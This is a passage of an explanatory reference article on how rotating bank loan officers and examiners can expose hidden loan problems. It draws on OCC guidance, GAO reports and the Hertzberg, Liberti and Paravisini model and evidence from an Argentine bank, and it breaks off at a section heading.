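# Rotating bank supervisors and loan officers to surface concealed problems

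## Who is rotated in banking, and what is rotation for?

Rotation in banking means moving a person from one borrower or bank to another on a schedule, regardless of performance. Banks rotate loan officers, the employees who recommend loans to companies and report on those companies' condition. Public authorities rotate examiners, also called supervisors, who check whether a bank is sound and obeys the rules. The person who holds the assignment is the incumbent, and the person who takes it over is the successor.

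Other professions also rotate staff. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, mention the audit partners of listed companies, whom US law has required to rotate since 2002, as well as diplomats and state government auditors. They also note that Moody's and S&P began rotating their credit analysts under pressure from investors and regulators. The idea is much older than these rules. The sociologist Max Weber thought rotation made officials easier to monitor, and the economist Bengt Holmström argued in 1982 that it gives an employer "independent readings" of the conditions in which people work, meaning assessments that do not depend on what the incumbent reported or recorded.

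An employer needs such a reading because loan officers and bank supervisors know more about the borrowers and banks they monitor than their superiors do. A bank's head office cannot visit every borrower, and a public authority cannot sit in every bank's credit meetings. Each relies on someone closer to the facts, who may have missed bad news or prefer to keep it quiet.

### One loan, from the borrower to the examiner

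A loan can be in trouble before the borrower misses a payment. *Rating Credit Risk* (2001), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives the example of a company in the third year of a seven-year loan. The company has made every payment on time, but its business is weakening, and next year's projected cash flow will not cover what it owes. The OCC wants the bank to lower the loan's rating when the risk rises, rather than wait until the cash runs short or the company defaults. Until then, anyone who wants to hide the problem can point to the perfect payment record.

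The news comes first from the company's managers, who have an interest in keeping the lender calm. The loan officer gets two kinds of information from them. Hard information consists of facts that another person can verify, such as a missed payment, the value of the collateral or the company's debt. Soft information consists of judgments that others cannot verify, such as whether the managers are competent and trustworthy or whether their accounts are reliable. Hertzberg and colleagues describe officers gathering both kinds through regular personal contact with borrowers. Soft information matters more than usual for the weakening company, because its verifiable history is still good.

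A loan officer may fail to notice that a borrower is in trouble. In Hertzberg and colleagues' model, an officer watching a troubled borrower sees either bad news or nothing, and a skilled officer is more likely to see the bad news. Head office cannot tell an officer who saw nothing from one who saw trouble and kept quiet, because both report no news.

If the officer does notice, she reports it mainly by downgrading the internal risk rating, the bank's own score for how likely a borrower is to default. The OCC expects banks to use this rating in deciding who may approve a loan, what interest to charge, how often to contact the borrower and how much money to set aside against losses. US regulators also have a common scale for problem loans, which runs from "special mention" (a potential weakness that deserves attention) through "substandard" and "doubtful" to "loss". Healthier loans are rated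 "pass", and the weakening company's loan keeps that rating until someone downgrades it.

The OCC expects someone independent, usually the bank's credit review staff, to verify loan ratings so that management doesn't have to take the loan officer's word for them. It also wants a formal review of every loan at least once a year, but it lets banks leave smaller loans out of the periodic reviews as long as the borrowers are paying. This saves a good deal of work, but it would miss a small loan to a failing business that is still paying on time.

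Managers can also keep problems from being reported. The OCC tells its examiners to watch for pay schemes that encourage lenders and management to understate risk, either to make the bank's risk-adjusted returns look better or to win business with lower prices. It warns of banks where reporting a problem means handing the customer to a troubled-loan specialist, so lenders and managers "hide" problems to keep the relationship. Some bankers are also too optimistic or have lent only in good times. The OCC concludes that loan officers and line managers can quite easily rate a loan a step or more better than it deserves.

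When a bank rates many of its loans too favorably, it sets aside too little for losses, and its capital looks larger than it is. OCC examiners therefore rate a sample of loans themselves and compare the results with the bank's ratings. If they find significant errors in more than about 5 percent of the loans they review, or 3 percent of the dollar amount, they must look for the cause and decide whether to widen the sample.

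The check is limited because the examiner sees only the loans in the sample, and the bank's own staff largely write the file on each loan. A competent examiner can draw a different conclusion from the same file, and often that is enough. But when the file itself is wrong, the examiner needs evidence that the bank neither produces nor controls, such as a customer's direct confirmation of a debt or the ratings that other banks give the same company.

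An examiner who finds a problem must still report it upward within the public authority, where the rating applies to the bank rather than the borrower. US regulators rate banks with a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The overall score is a judgment rather than an average, and regulators typically consider enforcement against a bank that scores 3 or worse.

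On 4 December, the FFIEC (2026), the council through which US regulators set common standards for examining banks, finished the first comprehensive revision of the CAMELS rating system in 30 years. It kept the basic structure and recommended that its member agencies adopt the new version. OCC examiners will keep using the old version until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

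Under the draft that the council published for comment in May in the Federal Register (2026), weak risk management would generally earn a bank a management score of 3 or worse only where it creates material financial risk. Examiners could still give such a score for unreliable financial or regulatory reporting alone, so a bank with false records could still be marked down. The council also cites research finding that CAMELS scores contain information that outsiders cannot readily get from balance sheets. So some of what examiners know is soft information, and their superiors depend on them for it much as a bank depends on its loan officers.

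News of problems can also be lost at this last stage. For *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, interviewed examiners about four banks. The examiners were from the FDIC, the agency that insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. In two of the four cases, they described managers substantially changing or deleting findings without consulting the people who had made them. One examiner in charge, the official who leads the examination of a particular bank, learned that findings had been deleted only on seeing the final report sent to the bank. GAO did not choose its sample to represent the whole agency, so these accounts show that such things happen but not how often.

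Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023 at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion to the deposit insurance fund, are a different case because examiners had already documented the trouble. GAO found that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had identified numerous concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions. A new examiner would have had little to uncover, and the failure lay in how the agencies responded to the findings. Rotation helps uncover problems that someone has hidden or overlooked, but it does much less about known problems that nobody acts on.

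### The loan officer's two jobs

The loan officer has the most conflicted position of anyone in this chain. She helps decide how much the bank lends to a company, looks after the loan, and tells the bank how likely the company is to repay. Hertzberg and colleagues call the first two tasks active monitoring and the third passive monitoring. The conflict comes from giving both to one person, because when she reports that the company is in difficulty, she is also reporting on her own work.

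A downgrade can therefore hurt or help her reputation. Her superiors may conclude that she lent unwisely or managed the loan badly, but they may also conclude that she is alert, since a careless officer would not have noticed the problem. She has a reason to keep quiet if the state of the loan reveals more about her ability than her skill at spotting trouble does. Hertzberg and colleagues treat this as the normal case, but it need not be. If the bank valued early warnings highly enough, the same officer would report the problem at once.

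Pay can have the same effect. At the bank that Hertzberg and colleagues studied, officers received a fixed wage and a discretionary year-end bonus. The expected bonus rose with the revenue from the companies they managed, and no contract tied it to the accuracy of their ratings. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) warns examiners about pay packages that reward lending volume without regard to loan quality or the prompt recognition of risk.

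Some banks take the rating of loans away from the loan officer and give it to a separate credit department. The OCC accepts that this makes ratings more objective, but it notes that a credit analyst may be less sensitive to the subjective side of a lending relationship than the officer who deals with the borrower. The officer has both the soft information and a motive to suppress it. Many banks compromise by having a lender and a credit officer agree on the rating.

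Paying officers for each downgrade they report can give them a reason to recommend loans that are likely to go bad. Rotation avoids some of these difficulties. The officer who knows the borrower still recommends the loans and reports problems with them, but she knows that another officer will soon review the same company.

### Two purposes under one name

Rotation helps the bank here mostly before anyone moves. The successor did not make the loan, so its poor state does not count against her, and she gets credit for finding the problem. The incumbent can foresee this. If she stays silent and her successor exposes the problem, she appears both to have managed the loan badly and to have failed to notice. If she reports it first, she at least gets credit for noticing. This works only if she expects the rotation, her successor has a fair chance of finding the problem, and someone above them compares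 their accounts. The bank benefits through the incumbent's own report, which draws on everything she knows.

The usual argument for rotating examiners is that they can grow too close to the banks they supervise. Officials worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. GAO's *Big bank regulators at risk of influence?* (2019) describes capture as generally more subtle than bribery. Staff who move between regulators and banks form friendships and career ties, and an agency that depends on banks for its funding may face pressure to please them. In what GAO calls cultural capture, regulators come to share the industry's views, usually through common schooling or experience. This can happen to an examiner who hides nothing but has come to see a bank's habits as normal.

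Rotation addresses part of this by cutting short the personal relationship between an examiner and a bank's managers and bringing in somebody who has not yet grown used to the bank. It does nothing about an agency's funding, and it doesn't help much with cultural capture if the successor went to the same schools and worked at the same firms as the incumbent. The European Central Bank (ECB) goes a little further to address cultural capture. Its *Joint Supervisory Teams* explains that each large euro-area bank has a team of ECB and national staff, led by a coordinator who serves for three to five years and generally comes from a different country than the bank.

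The benefit of rotating examiners comes mostly after the handover, from what the new examiner notices. It therefore depends on that examiner's skill and the evidence available. Replacing an experienced examiner with a novice may leave the supervisory authority less informed.

The two purposes overlap. The OCC observes that a loan officer's close contact with a borrower can compromise her objectivity, so moving her also breaks up a cosy relationship. The threat of exposure could work on examiners too, since an examiner who has rated a bank 2 for four years will face questions if his successor downgrades it to 4 within months. But an examiner has less to hide than a loan officer, because he did not make the loans. When GAO urged the FDIC to rotate the case managers who coordinate its dealings with large banks, it argued that long assignments breed close relationships that threaten the managers'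 independence, and did not rely on the threat of exposure.

The best evidence on rotation is about people who report on their own work, while the official rules on examiners rest mainly on the danger of examiners becoming too close to the banks. Hertzberg and colleagues wrote in 2008 that rotation was widely used without any empirical support for its effect on incentives. They then found that loan officers at one bank in Argentina rated borrowers more accurately as a change of officer drew near. This is a good reason to think that people who expect a successor report more candidly about their own loans, but it supports moving an examiner every five years only indirectly. GAO supports its case with general standards for internal control and examiners' accounts of biased case managers, which are weaker evidence than a measured change in behavior.

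The same distinction matters for AI-run organizations, where AI systems make most of the daily decisions and write most of the records and reports. Would rotation still reveal concealed problems if each new overseer had to work from the same AI-written records as their predecessor?

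## Why would a loan officer report bad news just before being replaced?

A loan officer who has kept quiet about a bad loan for two years may still report it in the third, because someone else is about to look at the same borrower. Hertzberg and colleagues set out this reasoning in a small mathematical model. The model leaves out most of a lending relationship, and the bank in it uses the officers' reports only to judge the officers.

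### Three periods and two officers

The model follows one borrower over three periods. Officer x looks after the borrower in the first two. In the third, either x stays or officer y takes over. The bank commits to one or the other at the start, so x knows whether y will take over.

Each officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and nobody knows which, not even the officer. She only wants the bank to think she is skilled. A skilled officer sets better lending terms, so her loan turns out sound with probability p > 1/2, compared with 1 − p for an unskilled officer. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability q > 1/2, and an unskilled officer with probability 1 − q.

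In the model, an officer who notices trouble can send the bank a report that it can verify, and no officer can invent bad news. When an officer reports nothing, the bank can't verify whether the officer noticed any trouble. Hertzberg and colleagues left out good news because no officer has a reason to hide it.

The bank doesn't pay officers according to their reports. Ratings may be based on information that a court could not easily verify or that the bank would not want to make public, so a contract that tied pay to ratings would be hard to enforce. The officer's only motive is therefore reputation.

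### Why she hides the news, and why she waits

Reporting a bad loan hurts x's reputation as a lender but improves her reputation for spotting trouble. Which effect is larger depends on p and q. A skilled officer's loan goes bad with probability 1 − p and she notices with probability q, so she reports a bad loan with probability (1 − p) × q. For an unskilled officer, those probabilities are p and 1 − q, so she reports one with probability p × (1 − q). The bank initially thought x was equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, so a report improves its opinion of her only if (1 − p) × q > p × (1 − q), which simplifies to q > p.

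So when p is larger than q, she is worse off reporting honestly. The cutoff is exactly p = q largely because the model assumes that an unskilled officer is the mirror image of a skilled one, and a less symmetrical model would put it somewhere else.

She also has a reason to put off the decision. The borrower's condition can improve or worsen by chance between the first and second periods, and if a bad loan recovers, the bank never learns that it was bad. Staying silent in the first period keeps that chance open and loses her nothing, because she can still report in the second. By then she can no longer hope for a recovery, because the model allows no further change before the third period.

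Waiting also makes the eventual report less damaging, because a loan that is bad in the second period may have gone bad through no fault of the officer's, so the bank draws a weaker conclusion about her skill. If s is the probability of a chance change, she gains by reporting in the second period when q exceeds p − s × (2p − 1), rather than p. With p at 0.8 and s at 0.1, the cutoff falls from 0.80 to 0.74. Some officers would therefore report late even if nobody were going to replace them, but an officer with q below the cutoff would hide the problem permanently.

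Officer y, who did not set the terms of the loan, has nothing to lose by reporting that it is bad. In an extended version of the model, she also has a reason to report early, because doing so protects her from blame for the same problem later. Hertzberg and colleagues therefore insist that bad news must be verifiable. Otherwise, a successor would have an incentive to call every loan she inherited bad.

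### An example with numbers

The calculations in this example are this reference's own, not Hertzberg and colleagues'. They assume p = 0.8 and q = 0.75 and leave out chance changes in the borrower's condition. The example has 2,000 officers, half of them skilled, with one loan each.

| | Skilled officers | Unskilled officers |
|---|---|---|
| Loan is sound | 800 | 200 |
| Loan is bad, officer notices | 150 | 200 |
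| Loan is bad, officer does not notice | 50 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose first that an officer who has noticed trouble reports it. Of the 350 officers in her position, 150 are skilled, so the bank now gives her a 150/350 = 0.43 chance of being skilled. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.075 / 0.175 = 0.43.

Suppose instead that no successor is coming and she says nothing, like every other officer in her position. The bank can't tell its 2,000 officers apart. Half of them are skilled, so its estimate of the chance that she is skilled stays at 0.50, and she is better off hiding the problem.

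Now add a successor. She is as likely to be skilled as not, so her chance of noticing a bad loan is the average of 0.75 and 0.25, which is one half. Of the 1,000 bad loans, successors find 500. Skilled officers made 100 of those and unskilled officers made 400, so the bank gives an officer whose bad loan has come to light a 100/500 = 0.20 chance of being skilled. The other 1,500 loans show no problem, and skilled officers made 900 of them, so an officer who escapes exposure rises to 900/1,500 = 0.60. An officer who knows that her loan is bad faces even odds of either result:

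0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40

Reporting gives her 0.43, so she reports. (Averaging the two outcomes is legitimate because the model makes her satisfaction rise in a straight line with her reputation. Hertzberg and colleagues say that other rising functions give similar results.)

Once the bank expects officers to be candid, staying silent becomes even riskier. The only officers who then stay silent about a bad loan are the 50 skilled and 600 unskilled ones who failed to notice it. If a successor finds the problem, the bank concludes that the previous officer both made a bad loan and missed the trouble, and it puts her chance of being skilled at 50/650, or 0.08. If she stays silent, the estimate she can expect on average drops to 0.35.

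Rotation does not always lead the officer to report bad news. If p stays at 0.8 but q is below about 0.70, she hides the problem even with a successor on the way. Above about 0.73, she reports it. Between those values, her choice depends on what the bank expects of her. At q = 0.71, for instance, reporting gives her 0.38. Silence gives her 0.40 if the bank assumes that everyone hides bad news, but only 0.36 if it assumes that everyone reports it. Hertzberg and colleagues found the same three ranges algebraically. In the middle range, officers could routinely report problems at one bank and hide them at another, even if the banks had identical rules and equally able officers.

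The table also shows that without rotation, the bank learns of none of the 1,000 bad loans. With rotation, incumbents report the 350 they noticed and successors find half of the remaining 650, for a total of 675. If incumbents had kept quiet, successors would have found 500. The threat of exposure therefore uncovers 175 more bad loans, and the bank learns of 350 of the 675 before the handover. At the bank in Argentina that Hertzberg and colleagues studied, the reports were less evenly split, with downgrades far more common before a handover than after it.

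The threat of replacement doesn't help uncover the 650 bad loans whose officers noticed nothing. An officer who has talked herself into trusting a borrower isn't hiding anything, so the prospect of a successor doesn't change her behavior. Rotation can help here only through the successor's fresh look at the loan. In a separate line of theory, Müller (2010) proposes job rotation in *On Horns and Halos* as a remedy for confirmation bias, which he describes as an unintentional and unknowing selectivity in the use of evidence.

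### What the argument needs

The threat works only if the successor has a decent chance of finding the problem. In the model, her chance is one half because she examines the borrower herself. If she relied on the same records as the incumbent, her chance would be lower and the incumbent would have less to fear. Even a short absence can help expose a problem. Prescott and Townsend (2005), in *Private Information and Intertemporal Job Assignments*, mention that banks often require certain employees to take a long unbroken vacation each year, which makes a fraud harder to keep up.

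The successor must also be willing to speak up. Hertzberg and colleagues' model assumes that she cares only about her own standing, which leaves no room for favors between colleagues. But all the officers in the Argentine division worked in the same building, and 12 percent of the firms at some point returned to an officer they had dealt with before. In practice, two officers who expected to inherit each other's loans might agree to keep quiet.

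Management must then accept the successor's proof. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that rotation disciplines officers only where the information is hard, meaning that others can verify it. A bank can check whether an officer took account of a particular accounting ratio, or overlooked a document that contradicts a more reliable one. It can't easily check whether a farmer is honest or has friends who would help him through a bad year. If the successor merely has a lower opinion of the borrower, head office can't tell which officer is right. It then can't fairly blame either of them if the loan fails, so both have a reason to slacken.

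Rotation can uncover a concealed judgment only if the facts behind it left some record. This is a problem because soft information, which is hard to document, also gives a loan officer the most room to shade her ratings. In Argentina, the facts usually did leave a record. Bhowal and colleagues point out that borrowers there paid interest during the life of the loan and had documents on file, so a new officer who suspected trouble had evidence to show her superiors.

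Finally, the incumbent must still care about her reputation after handing over the borrower. Bhowal and colleagues note that outgoing officers mostly stay within the organization, so management can still hold them to account if concealed problems are discovered later. In the Argentine sample, all but one of the officers still worked for the bank at the end of seven years. An officer about to retire would have much less reason to worry about being found out.

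An officer whose reputation is already settled has less to gain from reporting than one about whom the bank is undecided. Suppose, with the same p and q, that the bank starts out 95 percent sure she is skilled. If she reports the bad loan, the bank will be 93 percent sure. If she stays silent and a successor is coming, it will be about 90 percent sure on average. She should still report, but doing so gains her only about three percentage points.

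*On the incentive effects of job rotation* (Hakenes and Katolnik, 2017) models this fading of incentives. An employee works hardest to impress the firm when she is new, and less hard as it learns how good she is. Moving her to a job where her ability is uncertain makes her work harder again, but frequent moves leave her less time to benefit from the reputation she earns. Because of this trade-off, the model has a single best interval between moves.

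Taken literally, Hertzberg and colleagues' model implies that the bank should rotate officers after every period. They attribute this to two drawbacks of rotation that they left out: the bank may lose what the incumbent knows about the borrower, and an officer who expects to leave soon has less reason to learn about the borrower in the first place. The model can explain why officers report more bad news just before a handover, but it can't show that three years is the right length for an assignment.

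### The older theories of rotation

Holmström's remark about "independent readings" comes from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Moral hazard is the tendency of people to slack off or mislead their employer when it can't see what they do. Holmström concluded that comparing workers is useful only for the information it yields, and that competition has no value in itself. Officer y's report is valuable even though she isn't competing with x. She looks at the same borrower but did not affect its condition, so her report helps the bank separate x's skill from the borrower's luck.

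Other economists explained rotation by the ratchet effect. Ickes and Samuelson (1987), in *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations*, asked why Soviet enterprises and the US military kept transferring people between jobs when each transfer wasted the skills specific to the old one. They reasoned that a worker in an unusually productive job has a motive to hide this by working slowly, because an employer who found out would demand more for the same pay. A worker who knows she will soon move can work as hard as she is able, because the tougher terms will fall on her successor.

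The same reasoning applies to what employees tell their employers. In Arya and Mittendorf's *Using Job Rotation to Extract Employee Information* (2004), an employee who is about to move speaks freely because the firm will use her report mainly to evaluate the person who takes over the task. Prescott and Townsend similarly find that an agent reports truthfully as long as his pay doesn't depend on the report, so the employer gets the information at no cost.

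In these theories, a departing employee is candid because bad news can no longer harm her career. In Hertzberg and colleagues' model, bad news does harm her career, but she reports it because being exposed by her successor would harm it more. The two accounts need opposite conditions, and Hertzberg and colleagues note that the ratchet argument holds only if past performance doesn't affect career prospects. If a bank stops holding an officer responsible for her old loans once she hands them over, she can speak freely but has no reason to fear what her successor finds. If the bank still holds her responsible, she has a reason to report problems before her successor finds them, but she also had a reason to hide them until then. An outsider can tell which kind of bank it is by checking whether officers who downgrade their own long-standing borrowers later manage fewer borrowers.

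## What happened when one bank moved its loan officers every three years?

At the Argentine bank, officers who downgraded their own long-standing borrowers went on to manage fewer firms. Reporting bad news harmed their careers, so they had a reason to hide it. Hertzberg and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The published abstract reports the main findings in the same direction but gives no figures, so the numbers here come from their April 2008 working paper and may differ from those in the journal's tables.

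### The bank and its rule

The study covers the small and medium business division of a large multinational bank, which lent to companies with net sales below $50 million. Hertzberg and colleagues collected its internal records by hand for December 1997 to December 2004. The records cover 1,248 firms, 100 loan officers and 4,191 relationships, meaning periods in which one officer looked after one firm. The firms had all begun borrowing from the bank in 1997, when it expanded in Argentina. The median officer looked after ten firms at a time.

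Every month, the officer gave each of her firms an internal risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5. She could choose freely among 1, 2 and 3, but she had to give a firm in default or foreclosure a 4 or a 5. Ten percent of the firms rated 1 defaulted within a year, compared with 37 percent of those rated 2 and 49 percent of those rated 3, so a downgrade from 1 to 2 was a serious warning.

The bank's credit policies recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years, but managers did not always follow this. In the first two and a half years of a relationship between an officer and a borrower, the chance that it would end in any given month was below 5 percent. That chance rose above 15 percent in months 34 to 36, then fell by half over the next six months. Of the relationships that reached month 34, 58 percent ended within those three months.

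Most changes of officer were no use for studying rotation, because the bank often handed a defaulting firm to a specialist in restructuring and foreclosure. In those cases the bad news caused the change, so poor ratings just before it would not be evidence of rotation's effect. The three-year rule avoids this problem because the timing of a rotation under it depended only on when the officer had taken over the firm, and she knew the date in advance.

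### Other banks' ratings as a yardstick

If an officer lowers a firm's rating in the third year, she may be admitting a problem she already knew about, or the firm may have got worse. To tell which, Hertzberg and colleagues needed an independent rating of the firm from the same month. Argentina's central bank kept a public credit registry in which every lender reported how much each borrower owed it and rated that borrower on a standard scale. The median firm in the sample borrowed from seven lenders, so ratings from other lenders were almost always available. The researchers averaged these ratings, giving more weight to lenders that had lent more.

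The other banks' ratings are still a useful comparison, even though their loan officers may also have hidden bad news. Those officers had their own handover dates and no reason to become more candid in the month when this bank's officer was due to move. A change that appears only in this bank's ratings, and only near its three-year handover, is therefore hard to attribute to the borrower.

They then asked how well the officer's rating predicted default once the other banks' ratings were taken into account. In simplified form, their model is:

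Probability of default within 12 months = Φ[(a + b(q)) × officer's rating + (c + d(q)) × other banks' rating + controls]

The function Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and q is the quarter, counted backward or forward from months 34 to 36. The controls allow for differences between officers and for anything that affected a whole industry in a given month. The coefficient of interest, b(q), measures how much more (or less) the officer's rating predicted in each quarter than it did on average in the relationships that never lasted 33 months.

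### Two years of decline and a recovery

At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, a borrower she rated 2 was 20 percentage points more likely to default than one she rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year, the difference was zero, so her ratings added no information to the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when she was likely to be moved, the difference was 28 points.

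The table gives the underlying estimates for the officers' ratings and for a separate rating that the bank's computer calculated. A value of 0 in the second column corresponds to a 5-point difference in default between firms rated 1 and 2, and a value of 1 to a 28-point difference. The last column shows the officers' average rating, adjusted for the other banks' ratings, in standard deviations, with lower numbers meaning more favorable ratings.

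| Months since the officer took over | Predictive power, officer's rating | Predictive power, computer's rating | Average level of officer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 0.57 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| 16–18 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| 22–24 | −0.30 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| 25–27 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| 28–30 | 0.89 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| 31–33 | 0.79 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 34–36 | 0.98 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| 37–39 | 1.04 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
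| 40–42 | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

The ratings became informative again abruptly. About two thirds of the recovery came between months 25–27 and months 28–30, roughly half a year before the likely move. If an officer had only been getting to know her borrowers better, her ratings would have improved gradually and would not have become less informative first. The raw correlation between ratings and later defaults follows the same pattern, rising from about zero in months 25–27 to 0.17 in months 34–36.

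The ratings could have lost their predictive power because officers made random mistakes in both directions or because they rated weak firms too well. The last column of the table supports the second explanation. The average rating drifted downward (toward "safe") during the first two years and came back up in the third, rising by about 12 percent of a standard deviation from its lowest point to months 31–33. On the bank's five-point scale, that is roughly as if one firm in eight had been rated a full grade riskier. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on predictive power, since the average fell again in months 34 to 36, when the threat of rotation was greatest.

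Hertzberg and colleagues also tested whether the pattern came from the kind of relationship that happens to last three years, since an officer might keep a firm longer when there is no bad news about it. They repeated the analysis on all relationships that had lasted at least 21 months, as if the rule took effect at the end of the second year. Predictive power did not recover at that false date, but it still recovered in the third year. The pattern also did not change when they accounted for each officer's monthly workload.

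### What the bank did with the better ratings

Hertzberg and colleagues tested whether the bank acted on its ratings by comparing how much it lent to each firm with what the same firm owed to other banks. A worse rating was followed by less lending, but the link was statistically significant only in the year before the three-year mark, not earlier in the relationship. They estimate that the bank cut lending by 5 to 8.5 percent to a firm that received the average third-year downgrade.

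Total lending rose as well. Between months 19–21 and months 28–30, the bank's lending to the average firm grew by 41 percent relative to other banks' lending. (This figure is a change in logarithms, which converts to about 50 percent.) Hertzberg and colleagues argue that once officers stopped giving weak firms good ratings, the bank could trust the remaining good ratings and lend more to the firms that had them.

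The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Lending responded most strongly to ratings in months 22 to 24, the quarter when the ratings predicted least. Total lending had also started to grow before the ratings improved. The bank may have had another reason to lend more to firms it had known for two years, and the officers' bonuses gave them a reason to recommend doing so. In the published abstract, Hertzberg and colleagues kept the finding that lending became more sensitive to ratings but did not mention the growth in total lending.

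### Was it the threat, and were the officers hiding something?

Ratings might become more accurate before a handover even if officers are no more candid. Suppose new officers tend to make mistakes with unfamiliar firms or cut their credit, pushing some into default. An outgoing officer who foresaw this might lower her ratings, and they would prove accurate without revealing any problem she had hidden.

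The bank enforced its rule loosely, which made it possible to check whether the pattern in ratings came from new officers harming the firms they took over. About 42 percent of the officers who reached the three-year mark kept their borrower through that quarter. Their firms had no new officer, yet the ratings followed the same course, losing predictive power through the second year and regaining it in the third. Hertzberg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference before the three-year mark between the officers who later moved and those who stayed. They also found that neither a firm's rating nor an officer's record of downgrades predicted who would move, so the bank doesn't seem to have chosen suspicious cases for rotation. The estimates for the two groups are imprecise, and the study could have missed moderate differences between them.

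This is the best evidence in the study that the expectation of a successor matters, whether or not one arrives. Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that a bank could rotate only some officers, chosen at random, and lose less of what they know about their borrowers. But an officer at this bank faced better-than-even odds of being moved in one particular quarter, and the data can't show whether odds of one in ten would have made her as candid.

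The estimates for months 40 to 42 suggest that ratings had lost their extra predictive power at firms whose officers had moved but kept it at firms whose officers had stayed. The theory predicts the opposite, because a new officer should rate candidly for a while and one who was not moved should become less candid. The result may be noise, since the margins of error are wide and there are fewer observations that late. In a separate comparison, Hertzberg and colleagues found that outgoing and incoming officers' ratings were about equally informative around the handover.

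The other check used the computer's rating. Every month, the bank's algorithm placed each firm in one of 30 categories using its financial statements, repayment history and collateral. Officers collected this information but had no say in the result. If the firms had become easier to judge in the third year, the computer's rating should also have predicted default better, but it didn't. None of the quarterly estimates in the third column of the table differs significantly from zero, and they show no dip and recovery.

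Hertzberg and colleagues also conclude that officers probably knew about as much in the second year as in the third and were keeping some of it back. They reason that because the computer's rating was equally good throughout, officers must have been gathering verifiable information equally well, which takes a lot of contact with the firm. This is plausible but not proven. An officer could collect the same documents every month and still ask a borrower's managers harder questions as the handover approached. The threat of a successor would then have made her look more closely, which also helps the bank, rather than made her admit what she already knew.

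Loan officers can also manipulate an algorithm's rating. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied lending based only on hard information by officers paid for volume. When a loan fell short of the cut-off, officers increasingly ran the application through again until it passed, and loans with more attempts were more likely to default. If the Argentine officers had manipulated the computer's rating in a similar way, especially in the second year, its predictive power should have dipped along with that of their own ratings. It stayed flat, which suggests that they concentrated on the rating they controlled outright.

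### What bad news cost an officer

Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they measured an officer's standing by the number of firms the bank assigned to her and how much those firms owed. For each officer, they separately counted the downgrades she made in the six months before a three-year mark, those she made in the six months after one, and those a successor made to a firm she had just managed. They counted only downgrades to 2 or 3, because downgrades to 4 or 5 were compulsory. They then compared each officer with herself over time to see how her portfolio changed after each event.

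| Event | Estimated effect on the number of firms she manages |
|---|---|
| She downgrades a firm 1–6 months before the three-year mark | 10 to 15 percent fewer |
| She downgrades a firm 7–12 months before the mark | about 8 percent fewer |
| She downgrades a firm within six months after the mark | no significant effect |
| Her successor downgrades a firm she used to manage | roughly 30 to 45 percent fewer |

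The percentages are approximate because Hertzberg and colleagues estimated the effects in logarithms, and the ranges reflect different sets of controls. They describe the penalty for being exposed by a successor as two to four times the penalty for reporting the problem oneself in one place, and as four to five times in another. Their estimates imply 2.3 to 4.5 times. On any of these figures, an officer who knew of a problem was better off reporting it herself if she thought her successor was fairly likely to find it.

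Some of the smaller effect may simply reflect the scheduled reassignment of the downgraded firm. For an officer with ten firms, a 10 percent loss is one firm, and the bank was about to reassign that firm anyway. Hertzberg and colleagues controlled for the number of handovers in which nothing went wrong, and the effect remained. Scheduled reassignment also couldn't explain why officers lost three or four firms when a successor exposed the problem.

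Officers behaved as though they understood these consequences. Downgrades were four times as common in the six months before the three-year mark as in the previous six months, and ten times as common as in the six months after it. Successors usually had little left to expose. They seldom downgraded anything, which also suggests that they weren't inventing bad news about the firms they inherited.

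The career effects help rule out other explanations of why rotation works. One explanation is that rotation breaks up collusion, in which a borrower does an officer favors in return for good ratings. If collusion were the main problem, downgrading a long-standing borrower would be strong evidence of an officer's honesty and should not hurt her career. The career effects also count against ratchet theories, in which a departing employee speaks freely because her old job can no longer affect her, since downgrades made just before the handover hurt these officers.

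The estimates of how much exposure hurt an officer rest on few cases. No officer had more than five downgrades by a successor, and most had none. The effect has the same direction in every version of the estimate that Hertzberg and colleagues ran, but its exact size deserves little weight.

### The officers who did not respond

The threat did not work on the oldest quarter of the officers, those over 38 in 2000, who did not change their ratings as the three-year mark approached. Bad news also had no significant effect on their careers, whether they reported it themselves or a successor exposed it. Hertzberg and colleagues attribute this to the older officers' already settled reputations.

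The summed coefficients show that older officers' ratings drifted toward optimism during the second year much as younger officers' did, but only the younger officers then corrected theirs. By months 34 to 36, the older officers' ratings were about 0.17 standard deviations too favorable by this measure, against 0.04 for the younger ones. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the threat of a successor has the least effect on senior people, whose judgment a bank may be least inclined to question.

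The optimistic drift was also stronger where the officer had increased the firm's borrowing most. This fits the theory, because an officer who has lent a lot to a firm is more responsible for how it turns out. Hertzberg and colleagues are cautious about both comparisons because the bank did not assign firms to officers at random, though they found that younger and older officers managed firms of similar size and ratings.

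### How far the result carries

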